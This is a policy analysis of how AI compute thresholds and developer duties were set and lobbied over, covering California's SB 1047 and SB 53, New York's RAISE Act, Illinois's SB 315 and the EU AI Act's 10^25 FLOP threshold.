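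The most detailed criticism of the threshold came in a letter from Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies. Only one of the letter's seven sections was about the threshold. The others covered perjury, civil liability, the state's economy, vague wording, the shutdown requirement and open-source models. The letter also argued that the bill violated the US Constitution by burdening commerce between states.

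Some of the firm's points about the threshold were weak. It called the $100 million test "largely meaningless" because many AI start-ups had raised more than that from investors. But the test counted only the computing cost of training one model, and a start-up that raises $150 million doesn't usually spend two thirds of it on a single run. The firm also warned in its letter that at least three existing models (Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4) already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. But that was the threshold for fine-tuning, and the firm had compared it with the models' original training runs. The threshold for original training was 10^26 operations, and the firm didn't claim that any of the models had crossed it.

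The firm made a better point about the fine-tuning threshold, which had no cost test and so could have reached small companies as computing got cheaper. Two weeks later, the August amendments added one. The firm also gave a fair warning about fixing any number in law when it recalled that American export controls in the 1990s restricted "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone.

Yet the same letter objected to letting the state update the number, saying the bill gave the regulator "far too much unchecked discretion". The bill required the regulator to follow technological developments, the scientific literature and accepted standards, and to consult industry. These constraints were loose, and a start-up might reasonably have wanted tighter ones, but rejecting both a fixed threshold and an adjustable one amounts to opposing any threshold.

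A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce had made that argument in the spring, telling the Senate committee that "such thresholds will become obsolete within a year". It also said that the definition was both too broad and too narrow, because a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. Its other objections concerned duties, liability and conflict with federal rules. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that lighter treatment for models built on existing ones would entrench the largest developers.

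One of the coalition's complaints backfired. An early version of the bill exempted developers that could show in advance that a model would have no hazardous abilities. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer can't test a model before training it. The Assembly committee agreed that the exemption made little sense and removed it, so every developer of a covered model would have had to do the safety work.

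Open-source groups also criticized the threshold. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI wrote to Wiener that the compute thresholds would become obsolete, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Google and Meta also sent him letters, but a Reuters report carried by ThePrint mentions only general concerns from Google and Meta's warning that the bill could make California unfavorable to AI development. Y Combinator, an early-stage start-up investor, organized a letter from founders who objected to holding developers liable for other people's misuse of their models.

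Very little of this fight was about the 10^26 threshold. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz did not ask for a higher one, and neither did the trade coalition in the passages that the committees quoted. Frontier developers had little reason to ask, since their training runs would soon have passed a higher threshold and the liability rules would still have applied. Start-ups and open-source developers had more reason to care about who was covered, and they obtained two cost tests.

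Nobody can say exactly what the campaign cost. California requires employers of lobbyists to report their spending every quarter and list the bills they lobbied on, but the forms, like the federal reports Kang used, don't show how much they spent on each bill.

### Anthropic's "support if amended"

Anthropic tried to change the duties the bill would place on developers instead of opposing the bill. In July it sent legislators a letter headed "Support If Amended", a standard way for an organization to say which changes would win its support. Anthropic asked them to drop "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement", in which a regulator tells developers what their safety plans must contain and can punish a poor plan before anything goes wrong. It wanted the bill to rely on deterrence instead, so that developers would write their own plans and the quality of a plan would count for or against them in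 court if a disaster followed.

The August amendments did much of what Anthropic had asked for. They removed the Frontier Model Division and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They made the quality of a developer's safety protocol relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. They also dropped the threat of perjury charges, which Andreessen Horowitz had attacked. Other companies and academics had lobbied too, so the changes can't be attributed to Anthropic alone, but the new text closely matches its central request.

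On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. Anthropic (2024) still objected that some enforcement before any harm had occurred remained in the bill. The Government Operations Agency could set binding requirements for private auditors, as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) explains. A year later, Anthropic wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the bill.

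By narrowing the penalties, lobbying also reduced S, the loss in the earlier test that a developer would face if its covert exit were exposed. Under the June text, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation, so the maximum penalty for a covered model was at least $10 million. After August, a developer that hid a training run and endangered nobody would have faced no such penalty. A court could still have ordered it to comply, and existing law on false statements to public agencies would still have applied.

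The bill kept some provisions that would have made violations more likely to be discovered. It protected employees who reported violations. It also required companies that rented out large computing clusters to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model, and to keep records for seven years. A developer with its own chips would have avoided most of the requirements on rented clusters.

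### The case for the bill

Supporters thought the opposition had exaggerated the bill's burden. Wiener pointed out that he had rejected a licensing system, automatic liability for damage and lawsuits by members of the public. He also argued that people could already sue a developer under California law if its model harmed them, so the bill mostly clarified what reasonable care meant. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig endorsed the bill, calling it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024).

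The Senate committee noted that the companies had already promised much of what the bill required. In 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, told the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate that such testing was "vital", though OpenAI could consistently reply that he was asking for federal rules. A law requiring testing should add only modest costs for a company that already does it. The main added burden would be the risk of lawsuits, audits and penalties, which is probably why the companies' letters concentrated on those.

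Supporters also lobbied for stricter rules, with some success. In the spring, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked for independent audits, saying that big technology companies shouldn't be "grading their own homework". The June amendments made audits compulsory from 2028, and the final text changed the date to 2026.

### The veto

Opposition in the Senate grew even as the bill became weaker. The Senate had approved an earlier version by 32 votes to 1. After the Assembly passed the final version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, the Senate agreed by 30 to 9, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The companies had failed to stop the bill in the legislature, but now they had to persuade only the governor. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the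 bill had received there.

Newsom criticized the threshold in his veto message. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a system, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. He wanted rules that rested on evidence and could adapt as the technology changed.

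The point about small models is true, but it supports adding rules for them more than it supports having none for large ones. The bill could also adapt in part, because it required the state to update the compute numbers every year. The $100 million test was fixed. Wiener had added it to reassure start-ups, and it replaced a clause that would have caught at least some cheaper models that performed as well as large ones. That concession made it easier to say that the bill covered only expensive models.

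Newsom's reasoning closely resembles the trade coalition's. In the spring the coalition said small models could be riskier than large ones, and by June it was complaining that the bill regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". On 22 August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, calling it premature. This is consistent with successful lobbying, though academics and open-source developers had made similar arguments about size and risk.

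Newsom also had his own doubts. In the week of Wiener's town hall, before the June amendments and most of the companies' letters, he said he worried about over-regulation but took warnings from AI developers seriously. He also didn't accept OpenAI's main argument. His veto message said that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing.

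Prominent Democrats had opposed the bill too. In a letter released by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote that the science of AI safety was too immature to support the bill's requirements and that companies might stop releasing models in California, as Meta had done with one model in Europe. Andreessen Horowitz had used the same example against the bill five days earlier. Lofgren did not mention the compute threshold in her letter. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct" of the bill.

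Lobbying probably made the veto more likely. The companies supplied arguments that Newsom used, and opposition from senior members of his own party made a veto easier to defend. But he was already wary of overregulation, so the campaign may have mattered a lot or very little, and we can't estimate p from one case. The victory was also brief, because in September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but imposed lighter duties.

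## How were the thresholds in later state laws drawn, and what did developers obtain?

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a panel of experts how California should regulate frontier models. The panel reported in June 2025, and Senator Wiener based SB 53 on its advice. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). New York and Illinois followed with their own laws, and all three states ended up with the same compute and revenue thresholds.

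### How California added a revenue test

In early July 2025, SB 53 covered anyone who had trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, so a start-up with no income would have had the same duties as Google. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a hearing on 16 July, that the expert panel considered compute an imperfect way to decide whom a law should cover. Wiener agreed to limit the bill to developers that also had more than $100 million in revenue the year before. The committee pointed out that Anthropic had used the same figure in its proposal for transparency rules, published nine days before the hearing.

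The panel's report gave this change only partial support. Like Heim and Koessler, the panel thought compute worked best as a first filter, but it also advised against thresholds based on a developer's size. It argued that small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and risky models, and that a size test might catch big firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Requiring developers to meet both tests mostly avoids catching those firms, because a supermarket chain trying out AI doesn't train a model with 10^26 operations. But it worsens the problem of small companies building risky models, because it exempts them however much compute they use.

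Legislators changed the test again on 5 September, raising the revenue threshold to $500 million and splitting the duties into two tiers. The table shows what each version required of three hypothetical companies, each with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Yearly revenue | Text of 8 July | July committee amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | All duties | No duties | Lighter duties |
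| $300 million | All duties | All duties | Lighter duties |
| $2 billion | All duties | All duties | All duties |

Raising the figure to $500 million therefore helped only companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million. The leading developers' revenue was above both figures, and the smallest company ended up with duties it would not have had under the July amendments.

It's unclear who asked for $500 million. The request isn't in any of the letters quoted in the committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups were still objecting to any test based on company size, on the grounds that a small company can build a dangerous model.

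The September text also closed a loophole by counting the revenue of affiliates. The July version counted only the revenue of the "person" that trained the model, so a company with billions in revenue could have escaped the heavier duties by training its models in a subsidiary that had none. Revenue is difficult to hide because outside auditors check large companies' accounts, so a rich developer that wanted to escape those duties in secret would have to conceal its training compute instead.

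Another change to the definitions probably saved frontier developers more work than the revenue test did. The July text required a developer with one model above 10^26 operations to include all its foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data) in its safety plan, or explain why the ones it left out posed no serious risk. The developer also had to publish a report on each new model in the plan. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition complained that this treated all foundation models as frontier models and left developers to justify exclusions. The September text applied the duties only to models above 10^26 operations. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed within 10^26, as Kaplan wrote, this change exempted those models from California's reports on individual models.

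The coalition obtained several other changes it had requested in July. Besides ending the attorney general's power over the definition, legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, required less detail in published safety plans, and excused false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. They also let developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models used internally, instead of publishing the assessments. The coalition didn't get a threshold based on a model's risk or a 60-day grace period for fixing violations.

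The coalition called 10^26 a poor measure of danger, but the committee quoted nobody asking for a higher threshold. Chamber of Progress criticized a $100 million compute-cost test that wasn't in the July text, perhaps because it was thinking of an earlier version.

### OpenAI's request for equivalence

On 11 August, between the two rounds of amendments, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He asked California to consider a frontier developer compliant if it had signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice, or had made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He meant the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the federal government.

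OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and had already committed to working with CAISI on evaluations. If California had accepted the proposal, OpenAI could have met the state's requirements without doing anything new.

Lehane's proposal would have removed most of SB 53's effect on OpenAI, although he didn't mention the bill or its compute threshold. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI as having no public stance on the bill, which is accurate but incomplete.

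His best argument was that if a developer has already written a safety plan for European regulators, neither the developer nor the public gains much from a duplicate plan for California. He also argued that federal agencies can run tests that a state can't, because some tests require sensitive information and national security expertise.

Critics replied that the commitments weren't equivalent. California could not enforce the code if OpenAI signed it and then ignored it. The code requires developers to publish safety documents only when necessary for certain purposes, whereas SB 53 required publication in every case. CAISI is not a regulator, and a developer can end its voluntary agreement with the center or disregard test results. Lehane also urged California to spare smaller developers, but the July amendments had already exempted those with revenue below $100 million.

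The objections are stronger against the CAISI option than against the code, which demands more than SB 53 in some respects. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the American think tank CSIS, explains that the code requires outside evaluation of a model unless it is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find a suitable expert. SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators.

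But Lehane joined his two options with "or", so a developer could have chosen the weaker one. An agreement to let CAISI test a model wouldn't by itself require a company to publish a safety plan, report incidents to California or protect whistleblowers.

The legislature didn't adopt the proposal, but the September amendments included a much narrower form of equivalence. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that developers can follow in place of state rules, apparently those on incident reporting, if the federal standard is at least as strict as California's. Neither of Lehane's options seems to qualify, since the code is European and a testing agreement is not a law, a regulation or guidance. The clause could matter more if Congress passes its own reporting rules.

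### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. In a letter quoted in the committee's September analysis, the company wrote that it would prefer federal rules but that AI would keep advancing in the meantime. It argued that SB 53 would formalize practices that it and other frontier developers already followed, and that without the law, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety programs.

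By this account, the rule's yearly cost to Anthropic (B in the earlier test) was small. The law would also stop competitors from gaining an advantage by doing less. A company in that position has good reason to lobby to shape the law, and Anthropic's revenue figure appeared in the July text. Its support may well have been sincere too, since a policy can be both good for safety and cheap for the company that proposes it.

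Meta waited until the legislature had passed the bill, then called it a step in the right direction with room for improvement. The trade groups had by then obtained most of the changes described above, so the statement is weak evidence of what Meta wanted while legislators were drafting the bill. Google left the public argument to TechNet, a trade group that represents it and opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

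### New York replaces its own text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California settled on its final wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, on condition that legislators rewrite it, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. In this procedure, known as a chapter amendment, the governor and legislative leaders agree on new wording, the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature then passes the changes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), legislators introduced the replacement on 6 January 2026. Hochul signed it on 27 March.

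The table compares the two texts, using Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) and CSIS for the original scope, and National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) for the main changes.

| Clause | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed with the governor |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, or a distilled model that cost at least $5 million | Above 10^26 operations |
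| Who has the full duties | Developers that have spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Who has lighter duties | Nobody | All other frontier developers |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |

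The new scope is narrower in some ways and wider in others. A laboratory that spends $300 million training a model before it has anything to sell would have had the full duties under the June text, but now has only the lighter ones. However, the final text omits the June text's cost test, which, like SB 1047's, would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper.

Legislators narrowed the act by removing its clause on distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones. Distillation can produce a capable model with relatively little compute. CSIS suggests that legislators added the clause because of concerns about DeepSeek's cheap but powerful R1 model. It also points out that the clause would miss small, powerful models made in other ways, and thinks legislators probably removed it for that reason. The criticism is fair, but without the clause the act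 leaves out distilled models as well.

Developers obtained more from changes to their duties. The June text barred them from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the agreed text has no such ban. An earlier version also required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but neither provision is in the final act. CSIS reports that the audit requirement met fierce opposition. The agreed text also delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

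Hochul and the legislators also added provisions that the industry had less reason to welcome. A new state office will receive developers' reports, and the amendment published by the New York State Senate includes sections on rulemaking and on disclosures by large frontier developers. The sponsors also kept the 72-hour deadline.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta opposed the act through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, and that a trade group with ties to Google also opposed it. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, also criticized the act. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the weaker final text to a conflict between technology industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

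The lobbying probably mattered, but California's law also helped the companies. When the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June, no state had a frontier AI law to copy. By December, Hochul could ask for the text that California, another large state, had already enacted and at least one frontier developer supported. As with SB 1047, the companies also had only a governor left to persuade.

### Illinois copies the threshold and adds audits

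Illinois enacted its law, SB 315, in 2026. The state Senate replaced the bill's entire text and passed it on 21 May after four floor amendments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The General Assembly finished passing the bill on 29 May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

Illinois's law uses the same thresholds as California's, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that Illinois also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the revenue of affiliates toward them.

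Another Illinois bill, HB 3506, had based its threshold only on spending, according to CSIS. It covered a model if the developer had spent more than $5 million on compute for it and more than $100 million on models over the previous 12 months. This test could have covered a cheap model like R1 if the experiments behind it were expensive.

The Illinois General Assembly bill mentioned earlier, which joined its compute and cost tests with "or", offered protection to developers of models that met its definition. A developer that published a safety protocol and met the bill's other conditions would not have been liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Under such a law, a developer might lobby for a lower threshold so that more of its models qualified.

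Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed SB 315 before it passed, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). They did so even though the law requires the yearly outside audits that legislators had removed in California and New York. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

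The companies may have had several reasons. The audits don't begin until 2028, which gives them time to prepare and to seek a federal law that would displace the requirement. Developers that follow the EU's code already need outside evaluators for some models, although those evaluators test the models rather than check whether a company followed its own safety plan. The Illinois definitions also match those in California and New York, so a company can use one count of its training compute for all three states. A year earlier, Lehane had asked California to set a model for other states, and they followed it at least on the threshold.

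At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president had failed to act because many of them were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Two of the largest developers had just endorsed his bill, which complicates his account of the industry. But a company that supports a state law can still seek a weaker federal one, and it may prefer to help write a law that it expects to pass anyway.

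### Few models above the line so far

These laws currently apply to few models. CSIS reports that Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, was tracking three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS infers that in practice the state laws would cover only xAI and OpenAI. They probably cover more developers than that, since developers rarely publish their compute figures and outside estimates can miss models.

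Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The firm also notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users in the three states, wherever the developer is based.

The 10^26 threshold covers little today, which helps explain why developers could accept it and concentrate on the duties. The last table shows how each law changed. The text of SB 315 replaced an unrelated text in one step, so the first threshold listed for it comes from the earlier Illinois bill.

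| Law | First threshold | Final threshold | Duties dropped | Duties kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26, with no revenue test (July 2025) | Above 10^26; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Outside audits from 2030; publishing internal-use risk assessments; reports on models below 10^26 | Safety framework, reports on new frontier models, incident reports, whistleblower protections |
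| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 and $100 million in compute, or a distilled model costing at least $5 million | As in California | Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models; audits and whistleblower protections from an earlier version | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than $5 million on the model and $100 million on models over 12 months (HB 3506) | As in California | No major duty known to have been dropped | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, internal-use risk summaries, yearly outside audits |

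## Who has tried to raise the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and has it moved?

Several parties in Europe have asked for a higher compute threshold, though hardly anyone did in the American state fights. Microsoft asked for 10^26 FLOP in June 2025, France and Germany pressed for an increase the same year, and outside experts advising the European Commission also recommended 10^26. The threshold was still 10^25 in early December 2026.

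### How 10^25 got into the law

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their risks. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose models (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). By autumn 2023, negotiators were discussing two tiers of duties, with the heavier ones for the most capable models.

In November 2023, before the threshold existed, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models. Their joint paper proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no penalties at first. Two start-ups had lobbied for light regulation, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, which had a former French digital minister as an adviser. They wanted the law to regulate what people do with AI and leave the underlying models alone.

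The lobbying effort failed, because the deal of December 2023 included binding duties for all general-purpose models and heavier duties for those above 10^25 FLOP. The threshold did not immediately harm the two start-ups, since neither had released a model near it. In explaining the deal, the Commission said that OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini were above the threshold.

The 10^25 threshold roughly described the frontier in 2023, and nobody had calculated that models become dangerous at that point. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, also think the number was probably meant to capture the most advanced models of the time. It's unclear whether negotiators seriously considered a higher number. An earlier draft of the AI Act, reproduced in Algolia's *Article 52a*, already included 10^25 and gave the Commission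 the power to change it.

### What the threshold does, and how the Commission can change it

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks", according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. The argument must be based on what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model, using criteria such as its size, training data and number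 of registered users.

The threshold therefore mainly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case. Today the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations has the heavier duties unless it persuades the Commission otherwise. If the threshold were 10^26, the developer would have only the ordinary duties unless the Commission examined the model and designated it. That difference is large when the regulator has few staff and many models to review.

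Under Article 51, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The Commission therefore has a duty to update the threshold, but it decides when an update is necessary. Once it adopts an act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three.

The article doesn't specify whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. It mentions better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it because they let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. It also mentions more efficient hardware, which is usually a reason to raise it because large training runs become cheaper and more common.

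"Updating" the threshold could mean raising it to keep pace with the largest training runs or lowering it to keep covering the same capabilities, and these aims diverge quickly. Suppose the largest runs grow fourfold each year, while better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability to a third. After three years, the first aim would require a threshold 64 times higher, at 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the second would require one 27 times lower, at about 3.7 × 10^23.

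### Microsoft's request

On 23 June 2025 Microsoft sent Germany's economics ministry a three-page paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. The German parliament's lobby register lists it under Microsoft Deutschland's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024). The paper is one of nine on the AI Act that the company sent to the German government between December 2024 and March 2026. The register publishes the papers, which makes this lobbying much easier to trace than lobbying in California.

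Microsoft argued that 10^25 was too blunt and covered less capable models than the Act was meant to cover. It asked for a faster delegated act to raise the threshold to 10^26 "in the near term", ideally before the duties began to apply on 2 August, which was 40 days away. Even if the Commission had acted immediately, the new threshold couldn't have taken effect in time unless Parliament and the Council had both agreed early not to object.

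The request was the seventh of nine points and took up two sentences. Microsoft accepted compute as an "imperfect quantitative proxy" for now, because the alternatives were worse. The amount of training data is a poor guide to its quality, and the amount of money invested is even further removed from what a model can do. Developers also have to track their compute for other parts of the Act, such as the rules on energy use. Microsoft thought direct tests of capability would be the best measure and wanted regulators to rely on these tests more as the tests improved.

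Several of its other points would have changed how the threshold applied. It asked the Commission not to count compute used to generate synthetic data, since developers often discard much of that data before training. It also objected to adding a modifier's compute to that of the original model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10^24 operations and a small company fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^23. The total is 1.01 × 10^25, so the small company could have become the provider of a systemic-risk model after doing about 2% of the computing. Microsoft warned that such a rule might discourage companies from making small safety fixes. That objection is reasonable whether or not the threshold should rise to 10^26.

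Microsoft had a reason to take its case to Berlin even though the decision belonged to the Commission, because a large government that wants a higher threshold is a useful ally. Member states sit on the AI Board, which discusses draft delegated acts, according to the European Commission, and they can block a delegated act in the Council.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group that counts Microsoft among its members, took a harder position a month earlier. BSA (2025) called a compute threshold "rigid" and "arbitrary" and asked for a qualitative test based on a model's core capabilities. It was objecting to the much lower threshold in the Commission's draft guidelines for what counts as a general-purpose model. It didn't ask for a change to 10^25, but its reasoning would apply to that threshold too.

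BSA also complained that companies would find it hard to plan because the Commission expected to keep updating its threshold. Andreessen Horowitz had made both complaints in California. A qualitative test would do little to solve the planning problem, since a developer can't know how capable a model will be before training it.

### Governments and independent experts

In the spring of 2025, before Microsoft's paper, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons that the threshold "should be adjusted over time" and supplemented with benchmarks. He said that large numbers of models were probably above it, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities were possible with less compute. The number of models above the threshold is a reason to raise it, while DeepSeek's result is a reason to lower it, and Regnier didn't say which the Commission preferred.

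France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold by July 2025 to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). That report appeared five weeks after Microsoft's filing, but the timing is poor evidence that Microsoft persuaded the German government. Both governments were probably already receptive, since they had opposed binding rules for these models in 2023 and had national companies to protect.

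Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold and including a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets developers contest the presumption, so they presumably wanted a clearer or easier procedure. Bengio had endorsed SB 1047 as a bare minimum the year before, so he probably didn't want weak regulation.

Erben, Lennart Heim and two colleagues made the most detailed independent case for 10^26 in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They thought 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. An agency that has to look at every model above the threshold may not examine any of them properly.

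They also accepted that improving methods were a reason to set a lower threshold. This worried them less because the Commission can still designate a model that falls below it. They did not mean 10^26 to be permanent, and suggested reviewing the number twice a year.

### What the Commission has done

The Commission planned to brief member states on updating the threshold at an AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025, but the Board's published list shows no meeting that month. The Board met on 24 October, two weeks after the Joint Research Centre published the experts' study. The threshold did not change afterwards.

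In February 2026 an internal Commission note set out priorities for carrying out the Act. They included a review of the compute threshold, according to the headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although governments and experts had urged it to. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months.

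Meanwhile the EU amended the Act itself, apparently without changing the compute threshold. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives developers of high-risk systems more time and simpler procedures, and bans AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). In 2025 the Commission had wanted to keep the threshold separate from these amendments, and it had little reason to reopen the question in Parliament because it can change the number by itself.

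The threshold showed no sign of moving in the autumn either. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the AI Board's meeting of 18 November and mentions standards of AI literacy, market surveillance and a review of technological developments, but no proposal on the threshold.

Raising the threshold would mean monitoring fewer models, which has probably become harder to defend politically. The Commission has been asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that systemic risk had shifted sharply during 2026. They called for full enforcement and wanted the EU to check developers' claims about compute, because the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare.

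### How many models are above each line

Public counts of models above 10^25 FLOP disagree. According to the CSIS count mentioned earlier, Epoch AI was tracking about 18 in May 2026, three of them above 10^26. Tech Jack Solutions, a less reliable source, counted 12 notable models in April and more than 30 in May, and both figures supposedly also come from Epoch AI. The jump from 12 to more than 30 is too big to come from a month of new releases, so the counts probably include different kinds of models.

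The number of models above a compute threshold depends heavily on the rules for inclusion. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts only notable models, such as those that are widely used or set a record. It also counts a model and its later versions as one if they share a main training run. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once, for example, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that counted versions separately would have a longer list.

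Epoch AI also forecast how many notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP. Its median forecast extrapolates from past trends in spending and in the number of models. The other two forecasts assume that AI investment either disappoints or booms.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
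| Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |

These forecasts have been too high so far. Epoch AI expected about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, but was tracking only three in May. Some of the gap may be models whose developers never published their compute, but some of it is probably real, since most of the 2026 Claude models did not exceed 10^26 FLOP.

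### Is a higher number a correction or a concession?

Self-interest explains at most part of the support for a higher threshold, because experts with no product to sell recommend the same number as Microsoft. The current threshold dates from 2023. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was near the frontier in 2024 and is far behind it now, yet the Act still presumes that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Commission could lift this presumption one model at a time through the rebuttal procedure, but a higher threshold would lift it for all such models at once.

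The case for raising the threshold to 10^26 has weakened since 2025. By the May 2026 count, the change would have cut the number of models under the presumption from about 18 to three. Erben and colleagues wanted regulators to examine 10 to 20 models, so the current threshold of 10^25 fits their range much better. (The match isn't exact, because the 18 include older models, and the true count could be higher.) A threshold of 10^26 would also have excluded most of the 2026 Claude models from the presumption, even though they are among the most capable in the world. The Commission could still have designated them, but only by reviewing each one individually, which a threshold is meant to avoid.

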